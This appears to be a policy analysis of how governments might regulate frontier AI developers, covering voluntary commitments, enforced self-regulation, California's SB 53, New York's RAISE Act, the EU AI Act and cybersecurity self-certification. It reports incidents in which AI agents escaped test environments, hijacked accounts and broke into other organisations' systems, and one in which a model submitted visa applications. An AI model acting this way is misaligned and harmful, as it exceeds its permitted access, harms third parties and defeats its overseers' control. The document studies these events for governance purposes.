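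**Delegation under a cap.** With b = 0.2, the government forbids anything above 0.8 and leaves the developer free below that. The developer chooses θ + 0.2 when the cap allows it and 0.8 in the other 40 per cent of cases. In those cases θ lies between 0.6 and 1 and averages 0.8, so the cap is also the government's best guess when it overrules the developer. The average loss is b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.029. With b = 0.4, the cap falls to 0.6 and restrains the developer in 80 per cent of cases, so the result is only slightly better than the fixed rule. *Optimal Delegation* (Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek, 2008) shows when a simple limit like this is the best the uninformed side can do, and this example meets its conditions.

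The cap works only if somebody enforces it. A developer that wants 0.9 gains by exceeding a cap of 0.8, and if nobody stops it, the public's loss returns to its level under full delegation, rising from 0.075 to 0.160 for b = 0.4. The fixed rule and the consultation also depend on enforcement, since both end in a decision that the developer would often like to ignore.

The model also assumes that the developer knows θ exactly, which is generous given how often developers' own tests have misled them. If the developer's best estimate is typically off by 0.2, full delegation with b = 0.2 produces a loss of 0.080 and has almost no advantage over the fixed rule. The model assumes that the government can find out nothing for itself, which METR's work at Anthropic suggests is too pessimistic, yet also that the government knows b, which it needs to set the cap. Too much caution is treated as equally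 bad as too much risk. Few people would agree if the risk might kill thousands, and giving that danger more weight would lower the best cap. Finally, the model assumes that the public agrees on one right amount, which leaves out the dispute about values.

The same arithmetic supports the complaint about over-cautious officials. If the developer wants 0.2 too much risk and the official who sets the cap wants 0.2 too little, the official sets it at 0.4 instead of 0.8. The public then loses 0.083 on average, about twice what it would lose if the developer were left alone. So a cap is justified only if the regulator has a fairly small bias and can enforce its decisions.

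### What companies did with earlier promises

A voluntary commitment is like a cap that the developer sets for itself and nobody else enforces. Developers have made such commitments since 2023, so there is some evidence of how well they keep them.

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the commitments into specific, checkable items and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score could mean that a company did nothing or that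 it did the work without disclosing it, and companies may have good reason not to disclose their security measures. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence that outsiders could not verify compliance than that companies broke their commitments.

Companies made a more specific promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports 20 signatories and a deadline of February 2025. Three months after the deadline, Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with a framework.

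*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded those twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. The criteria demand more than the companies had promised in Seoul, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke its promise. Companies generally failed to put a number on how much risk they would tolerate, which was one of the most common gaps and bears directly on the dispute about values.

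The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks independent experts to grade AI companies' overall safety work. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five others, including Meta and xAI, received a D or lower. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute favours strict regulation and chose what to grade, though the experts gave the marks.

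At least one company has clearly failed to do what it promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that reports a model's capabilities and test results. Google had committed to reporting these publicly, but it didn't publish the card until some weeks later. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* cites this episode and asks how the public could check less visible promises, given that a council inside Google DeepMind reviews how the company applies its own framework.

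Voluntary commitments have changed what companies do, since most of these frameworks would probably not exist without the commitments made in Seoul. They have worked best for promises that anyone can check by looking for a document.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. None of the victims had agreed to take part in a test.

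There were warnings before the attack. The agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to researchers cited in CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in late August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concludes from that report that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

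The New York Times reported on 29 September that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack (reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). In emails that the newspaper saw, they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

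凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the same investigation, adds that independent researchers had found flaws that exposed OpenAI's internal messages, its code and ChatGPT users' conversations. The researchers said OpenAI dismissed them at first. After the attack, the company paused training of its most advanced model and announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

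Ignorance does not explain all of this. If the newspaper's account is right, people inside OpenAI understood the weakness and told the executives who could fix it, but the executives put the release date first. This is what we would expect if the critics are right about competition, and it shows the limits of relying on concerned staff. The account depends partly on employees who spoke anonymously, and nobody has shown that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. A regulator reading OpenAI's published documents would not have known about the emails, but the two employees could have reported the weakness to the regulator.

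The later pause is some evidence for the other side. OpenAI made a real sacrifice by giving up a product launch. Public anger and the prospect of lawsuits may have helped persuade it, though these pressures came after the harm. Duball reports that one group has already filed a class action against OpenAI over the breach, arguing that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes incidents at two companies besides OpenAI. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own. Several companies made similar mistakes within months, so the problem is hard to blame on one careless company. The companies did disclose the incidents, which outsiders would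 otherwise have had trouble discovering.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September, the day the New York Times published its report, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign this one.

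The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Its starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
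2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Two weeks earlier, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modeled it on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

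The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty, and Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump defended this approach with an argument close to the one from developers' knowledge. He told reporters that the models were so complex that it was very hard for an outsider to get into them, and that companies understood they had to police themselves.

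In October the administration created a task force to watch over the companies, called the Super Intelligence Force after Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

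The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates given in the White House statement. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out several things the dates leave open.

| What each company has promised | Date | What remains open |
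|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | The company chooses the team |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | There is no date for finishing an audit |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | The "critical areas" that the controls should watch have no definition |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | There is no date for putting the safeguards fully into practice |
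| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The company promises only to aim for it |

A company that misses a date faces no stated penalty. In terms of the four jobs, each company writes its own standard and an outside auditor checks it, but nobody is assigned to penalise failure. In the delegation model, this is close to letting the developer decide alone. An auditor may show the board that the company has exceeded its own limit, but the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop it.

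Supporters see the accord as a sensible beginning. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, though one that leaves other questions unanswered. The Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) presents the December meeting as adding weight to the agreement. This view has some merit, because a dated promise to hire an auditor is easier to check than a promise to be careful.

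Critics doubt the companies' motives and find the wording vague. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, objected to trusting self-policing so much after the recent hacking incidents, and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing some of these things, or had promised to.

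The two sides disagree less about the four layers than about what comes after them. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress did that, the accord would have been a quick way to agree on the content of a law. But Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed. Meanwhile, companies continue to make voluntary promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed ten further principles in December 2026. The principles are named after Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles III had hosted a meeting on AI.

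## Rules that leave the method to the developer

The September accord leaves each company to write its own standard and gives nobody the power to enforce it. A government can still let companies write their own standards but make part of the work compulsory. How much the regulator then has to know depends on which part is compulsory.

### Four kinds of rule

A rule can specify the method (prescriptive), the result (performance-based), the planning process (management-based) or only a broad aim (principles-based). A requirement to test a new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks could take any of these forms.

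| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | What the regulator must know to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Run the model on 50 listed hacking tasks, 20 times each with listed tools, and do not release it if it solves more than ten | When writing the rule, which tasks predict real attacks; afterwards, only whether the developer ran them and how the model scored |
| Performance-based | Make sure that an unskilled person cannot use the released model to break into a fully updated hospital network | How to measure this, which means trying to get past the model's safeguards |
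| Management-based | Write a plan for finding and limiting the danger, including the result that would stop a release; follow it, keep records and revise it after incidents | Whether the plan exists and the developer followed it; to catch a bad plan, also what a good one looks like |
| Principles-based | Keep the risk that the model enables serious cyberattacks to an acceptable level | Enough to judge the developer's whole approach and defend that judgement in court |

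The prescriptive rule is the easiest to enforce because an inspector can use a checklist. But whoever writes the rule has to know in advance which 50 tasks matter, and once every new model solves most of them, the rule blocks all releases unless regulators rewrite it.

A performance-based rule leaves every choice of method to the developer, which is an advantage when the regulator knows less than the developer. But results are hard to measure when the rule is meant to prevent a rare disaster. Suppose one company's practices carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and another's carry a 1 in 100 chance. The safer company has a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one, and the more dangerous company has a 90 per cent chance, so ten years without a disaster is weak evidence of which kind of company the regulator is dealing with. The regulator has to measure a proxy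 instead, such as how long its own testers need to defeat the safeguards, which requires testers nearly as skilled as the developer's.

A broad principle remains useful as technology changes, but the regulator and the developer can sincerely disagree about what "acceptable" means. A management-based rule avoids that disagreement at first, because an inspector can check whether a company followed its plan without deciding how much risk is tolerable. The same disagreement arises once somebody asks whether the plan was good enough.

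### Rules that the firm writes and the state enforces

The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine the firm's knowledge with the state's authority in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). His scheme works like this:

1. Each company writes rules for itself, fitted to its own operations.
2. A government agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak.
3. A compliance group inside the company does most of the inspecting.
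4. If managers overrule the compliance group, its head must report this to the agency.
5. The agency audits the compliance group, and can prosecute a company for breaking the rules it wrote.

The company uses its knowledge to write the rules and carry out daily inspections, while the agency approves the rules and punishes violations. If the newspaper account is right, two OpenAI employees gave a warning before the Hugging Face attack, and management rejected it. Had the warning come from the head of a compliance group, the duty to report overruled warnings would have required that person to tell the agency.

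Braithwaite listed weaknesses in his own proposal. Agencies would have to read and approve far more rules than when one rule covers every company. Companies would try to write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law, and nobody could fully guarantee the independence of a compliance group that the company pays. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and Braithwaite made the idea part of a broader strategy in which the regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines to the loss of a licence. Persuasion should settle most cases, because both sides know the regulator can escalate. An AI regulator that cannot stop a release has much less leverage over developers.

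Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) examines a looser arrangement, in which the government orders firms to analyse their own hazards and plan for them but does not always approve the plans in advance. American food processors, for example, have to identify and monitor the points where contamination could enter. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits industries where firms differ too much for a single method and regulators struggle to measure results. Both conditions hold reasonably well for frontier AI. Planning can also teach a firm things it did not know. For example, an engineer who has to write down how a filter could fail may discover that nobody checks whether it is on.

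Some evidence suggests that compulsory planning changes what firms do. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared American factories in states that required plans for reducing toxic pollution with factories in other states. The requirement was associated with a fall of about 30 per cent in reported releases of toxic chemicals, although most of the states that imposed it did not make firms carry out their plans. The effect faded after about six years, possibly because firms find the cheap improvements in their first plan and fewer in later ones.

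Firms can also comply by producing the document without thinking through its contents. BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the local wildlife, though none live there, and its expert contacts included a scientist who had died years earlier. Federal officials approved the plan before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, evidently without checking its contents, so their approval added nothing. Other oil companies had nearly identical plans, some of which also listed walruses.

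A company can also write a careful plan that sets too low a standard and then follow it exactly. An inspector who only checks whether the company followed the plan will find nothing wrong. Someone needs the skill to see that the plan is weak and the authority to send it back.

### Pipeline cybersecurity before and after Colonial

In little more than a year, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) moved American pipeline operators from voluntary guidelines to prescriptive orders, and then to rules that specify results.

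Until 2021 the TSA relied on guidelines that pipeline operators were free to ignore. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that the TSA's pipeline security branch had shrunk to the equivalent of one full-time employee in 2014. The guidelines left operators to identify their own critical facilities, and the operators of at least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems that the TSA considered most critical had identified none.

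On 7 May 2021, criminals locked files on the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and shut the pipeline for several days, and filling stations in several states ran out of fuel. The attackers had used a stolen password for an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. Members of Congress later complained that Colonial had put off a voluntary cybersecurity review by the Transportation Security Administration.

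The TSA issued two emergency orders that May and July, without the usual period for public comment. The first made operators report incidents and name a cybersecurity coordinator. The second listed technical measures and set deadlines for them. Operators objected that many of these measures were designed for office networks. A company can restart an office computer overnight to install a security update, but restarting a computer that controls pumps and valves may mean stopping the pipeline. Operators could ask to use other measures, so a small agency had to judge alternatives one company at a time.

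In July 2022 the TSA replaced most of the list with four results. Operators had to:

- separate their control systems from their office networks, so that a pipeline could keep running safely if attackers got into the office;
- control who could get into critical systems;
- detect intrusions and respond to them;
- fix known software flaws in good time.

Each operator wrote a plan for achieving these results and submitted it to the TSA. Once the agency approved the plan, its inspectors could enforce it. The TSA called this approach performance-based, but the rule doesn't depend on measuring how secure a pipeline is. It is closer to what Braithwaite had proposed forty years earlier.

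The case supports letting the people who run a system choose the methods, since the agency's own list fitted the equipment badly, but it does not support leaving them unsupervised. Before 2021, when operators had full freedom, those running about a third of the most critical systems reported that they had no critical facilities. When operators were given freedom in 2022, they also had to convince someone else that their plan would work.

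The prescriptive orders also had some merit. A rule requiring a second proof of identity for remote access would probably have blocked the attackers' route into Colonial, and security engineers had recommended that precaution for years. A regulator doesn't need to know more than an operator to require something that nearly everyone in the field already accepts. But the pipeline case is weak evidence about results. Trade groups' approval of the 2022 version is unsurprising, since it gave companies more freedom, and nobody has shown that it prevents more attacks than the 2021 version did.

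### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that lawmakers regulating frontier AI begin with broad principles that leave the method open, such as requiring developers to reduce the risks of their systems to an acceptable level, and make the rules more specific as people learn what works. A few requirements could be specific from the start, such as which categories of information a developer must report about a model.

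Under the proposal, regulators would need powers to demand information, investigate, and correct practices that violate the principles. Before deploying a new system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent evaluators would also test models, but the government should urgently build enough expertise to judge safety cases without their help.

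Schuett and colleagues base this on seven assumptions and say that an approach that relies more on rules might be better if some of them are wrong. The effect would depend on which assumptions are wrong.

| Assumption | What would change if it were false |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Lawmakers could name the dangers and set specific limits that stayed useful |
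| Many safety practices are still new | Regulators could require the ones that are known to work |
| Developers are best placed to invent better practices | Fixing the method would cost less, since universities and others could improve it |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public's interest | Broad principles would need much less supervision |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Regulators could write detailed rules themselves |
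| Regulators can judge a company's practice better than they can write detailed rules | Principles would be very hard to enforce, and a few simple rules would be safer |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Companies would need specific rules in order to plan |

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about incentives is a problem for their proposal. A company willing to accept more risk than the public will interpret a vague principle in its own favour, which is a reason for specific rules. But it will also look for loopholes in specific rules. Schuett and colleagues conclude only that such a company needs close supervision under either approach.

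Rules that leave the method to the developer depend heavily on regulators being able to judge methods they could not have devised themselves. METR's work in 2026 suggests that outsiders can do this. Its reviewers found the faults in Anthropic's staff survey without having designed a better one. But Anthropic had given METR access to more than the published documents, and an equally skilled regulator without that access would do worse.

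The assumption that safety practices are new is less true than it was in 2024. After several companies' agents had escaped from test environments, monitoring agents that can reach the internet looked much more like a standard security measure, such as requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins, than a research question. A regulator could now require such monitoring through a specific rule and leave harder problems, such as telling whether a model is hiding its abilities, to a general principle.

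Both of the other industries discussed here moved in the opposite direction from the one Schuett and colleagues recommend. The TSA started with detailed orders and loosened them. American nuclear regulators also began with specific requirements, then moved towards principles from the 1990s because the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and the industry still found them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the companies because the US military had developed the technology. The TSA had no such advantage when it wrote its orders, and it had to rewrite them within a year.

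### Private standards as an alternative

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, would leave most of the rule-writing to private standards bodies, where companies, researchers and civil society groups agree on voluntary technical standards. They argue that broad principles give developers little guidance for day-to-day work, whereas a standard can be specific. The people closest to the technology help write it, companies can try rival standards and see which works, and the same standard can apply in many countries.

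Mueller and Yoo claim only that this arrangement compares well with actual governments, which also have to trade democratic control against speed. They concede that private standards do not bind anyone, that industry may capture the bodies that write them, and that the public has little say. They think careful design of the process and government support can keep these problems manageable.

Mueller and Yoo's argument is least convincing on whether companies would comply. They draw on the success of standards for the internet and mobile networks, but many of those standards needed little outside enforcement, because a company that ignored them sold a device that could not connect to anyone else's. An AI model works just as well for the customer if its developer skipped a safety test, although some buyers insist on security certificates.

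Private bodies may also be slower and less well informed than their supporters hope. Schuett and colleagues point out that consensus among many parties takes time, and that a standards body may lack the expertise and access to determine, for instance, which training data is dangerous. They would keep even voluntary standards fairly general for now.

After blackouts hit the north-eastern United States in 2003, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission authority over the reliability of the electricity grid. An industry association, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces the standards, including those for cybersecurity. The commission approves the standards and can ask for new ones. While California was considering an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, Christopher Covino proposed copying this arrangement for AI developers in an article for CEPA, a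 Washington think tank. Covino expected objections about self-policing and lax standards, and answered that Congress would have to create or choose a technically competent agency to supervise the industry body. The industry body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed in September 2026 would need similar government backing to bind developers that disliked its standards.

### California, New York and the European Union

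Three laws now apply some version of these ideas to frontier developers. The developer writes the detailed plan under all three, but the laws differ mainly in what a public authority may do with it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | The developer, on topics the law lists | The developer, on similar topics | The Act sets duties and the code describes how to meet them; the developer writes its own framework |
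| Declares that it is met | The developer | The developer | The developer, in a report on each model |
| Checks the declaration | The state emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can investigate | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| Penalises failure | The attorney general, through a court | The attorney general, through a court | The Commission |
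| Can an authority reject a weak framework? | No | No | In effect yes, by requiring stronger safeguards |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; Commission's powers from August 2026 |

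California's law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover matters such as how the company secures unreleased model weights and governs its own use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

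This is enforced self-regulation without the approval step. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty clause, under which a large developer can owe a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework. But no official can reject the framework for being too weak. A company that makes more commitments therefore has more ways to incur a penalty, and its lawyers would probably suggest replacing "we will" with "we aim to".

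Under this approach, developers design their own risk management and the state verifies their claims. Supporters call it "trust but verify", a phrase from an earlier expert report on frontier AI policy for California. Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may act too late if they wait, so the law makes companies produce information that can shape the next one.

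SB 53 provides more clearly for trusting developers than for verifying what they report. Kwon and Casper point out that the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) does not get the test data behind developers' summaries of internal use. Developers also don't have to send these summaries quarterly, because the law allows "another reasonable schedule" that they specify, as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) lists some mechanisms that could make up for this. Cal OES will publish anonymised information about incidents each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law annually, and employees who report problems have legal protection. That protection matters because an employee may be the only person able to tell the state that a company isn't following its framework.

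New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the final version does not include that ban. Unlike California, New York has a dedicated office, but Kwon and Casper found no protection for whistleblowers in the version they studied. Illinois also followed California's model, but it requires developers to commission outside audits as well.

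**The European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for meeting these requirements after consulting nearly a thousand companies, researchers and other groups. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest have to show this some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

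The code mostly regulates planning. Developers choose their own risk thresholds and safeguards, explain them to the AI Office, and usually have to bring in independent evaluators. But the Act also gives the Commission powers that neither state has. The Commission can test a model itself and, if it finds serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. So the Commission can find a developer's plan inadequate even if the developer followed it.

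The fines also differ greatly in size. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3 per cent fine is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. Such a company could treat $1 million as a minor cost of launching earlier, though it might still fear the publicity of a lawsuit.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

New York can't enforce its law until January. The European Commission has had its powers only since 2 August 2026, and its investigations of large technology companies have often taken years. Four months is too short a time to show how firmly it will use its powers. California's older law has produced more evidence, most of it about one company.

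In February the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). By September the group was alleging at least three violations that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published a framework in May to satisfy the law. The company promised in the framework to assess each new model for four dangers, including loss of control, and to assign the model one of three risk tiers for each danger. The documents released with its next major models, including GPT-6 Astra, did not mention any tiers.

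OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber capability. The Midas Project objected that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. Outsiders can see that the tiers are missing from the published documents, but not whether OpenAI assigned them internally. The attorney general could find out by demanding the records.

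The allegation also shows how little the law controls the content of a framework. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini. If OpenAI had never mentioned tiers, nobody could accuse it of leaving them out, and it could probably avoid the accusation in future by publishing a revised framework without them.

An official from California's emergency office told a legislative hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face had not met SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident when it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents had broken into computers without physically hurting anyone. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said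 the state should have adopted his earlier, stronger bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the year before SB 53 passed.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. This was useful advice, since OpenAI had just learned where the gap in the law was, but the wording still deserves review by someone outside the company. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. An agent that broke into a website and deleted public pages might fall outside that definition, as might the Anthropic model that submitted visa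 applications during a test.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had meanwhile opened an investigation. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and said it was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are far older than frontier AI, and does not cite SB 53.

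The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 would penalise the last of these only if the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. The unfair competition statute covers a wider range of misleading statements, but its ordinary civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, and the total depends on how a court counts violations.

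OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has identified, and said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Even if OpenAI is right about the other companies, its reply does not answer the allegation that it ran the tests without proper oversight, though it is a reason for a rule that applies to all of these companies.

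The investigation revealed at least one fact that SB 53 had not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, so even a state with legal power to demand records may struggle to get them from an unwilling developer. California is now asking for a court order to stop the risky testing. If it wins, a judge may have to decide what counts as adequate containment for such tests, which SB 53 left to the company.

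## Self-certification in cybersecurity

Under SB 53, a developer vouches for its own compliance, and outsiders have to take its word unless the attorney general demands the records. American defence contractors have vouched for their own cybersecurity on similar terms for about a decade, and government auditors have sometimes checked their claims.

### What a declaration consists of

A hypothetical machine shop with 40 employees makes aircraft brackets from drawings supplied by the US Defense Department. When it certifies its own cybersecurity, its declaration has five parts, and each can mislead the people who rely on it.

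| Part | For the machine shop | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A list of security requirements, such as controlling who can log in | The wording lets the shop decide how strict to be |
| Scope | Every computer that stores or handles the drawings | The shop forgets a computer, or leaves one out on purpose |
| Evidence | A written security plan, computer settings, logs and training records | The plan describes what the shop meant to do |
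| Signature | A senior manager affirms that the shop meets the standard | The manager is repeating what a technician said |
| Consequence if false | The shop loses the contract or has to pay damages | Nobody finds out |

The declaration may be false because the shop made a mistake or because it lied. Mistakes are likely when the standard is long. If the shop judges each of 110 requirements correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has an 11 per cent chance of getting them all right. The mistakes that go uncorrected also tend to overstate the shop's compliance. A technician who wrongly thinks a safeguard is missing will find it when trying to install it, but one who wrongly thinks it is in place has no reason to check.

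Clearer instructions or a second reviewer can correct mistakes, but only a real chance of being caught and punished will deter a company that knows its declaration is false. A manager who signs without checking falls between making a mistake and lying. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, a client note from the law firm Holland & Knight, that the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government, treats that kind of recklessness as knowing.

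### The 2019 audit of defence contractors

Since 2016, the Defense Department has required contractors that hold controlled unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). This information, such as a contractor's drawings, is not secret, but the government still requires people to protect it. The requirements come from NIST SP 800-171, and contractors had until the end of 2017 to put them in place. A contractor vouched for itself simply by accepting a contract with a clause requiring them, and the department usually did not check.

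The Secretary of Defense then asked the department's Inspector General to find out whether contractors were doing what they had promised. The Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) began with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. Auditors dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the work involved no controlled information, or the contractor kept the information on government systems. That left nine, and the auditors added a tenth to follow up on weaknesses they had found in an earlier audit.

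All nine contractors had deficiencies. The auditors found that some did not require a second proof of identity at login, enforce strong passwords, or find and fix known flaws in their software. Some failed to protect information on removable media such as USB sticks, or did not lock accounts after repeated failed logins. These are ordinary precautions, and the lack of a second proof of identity let attackers into Colonial Pipeline two years later.

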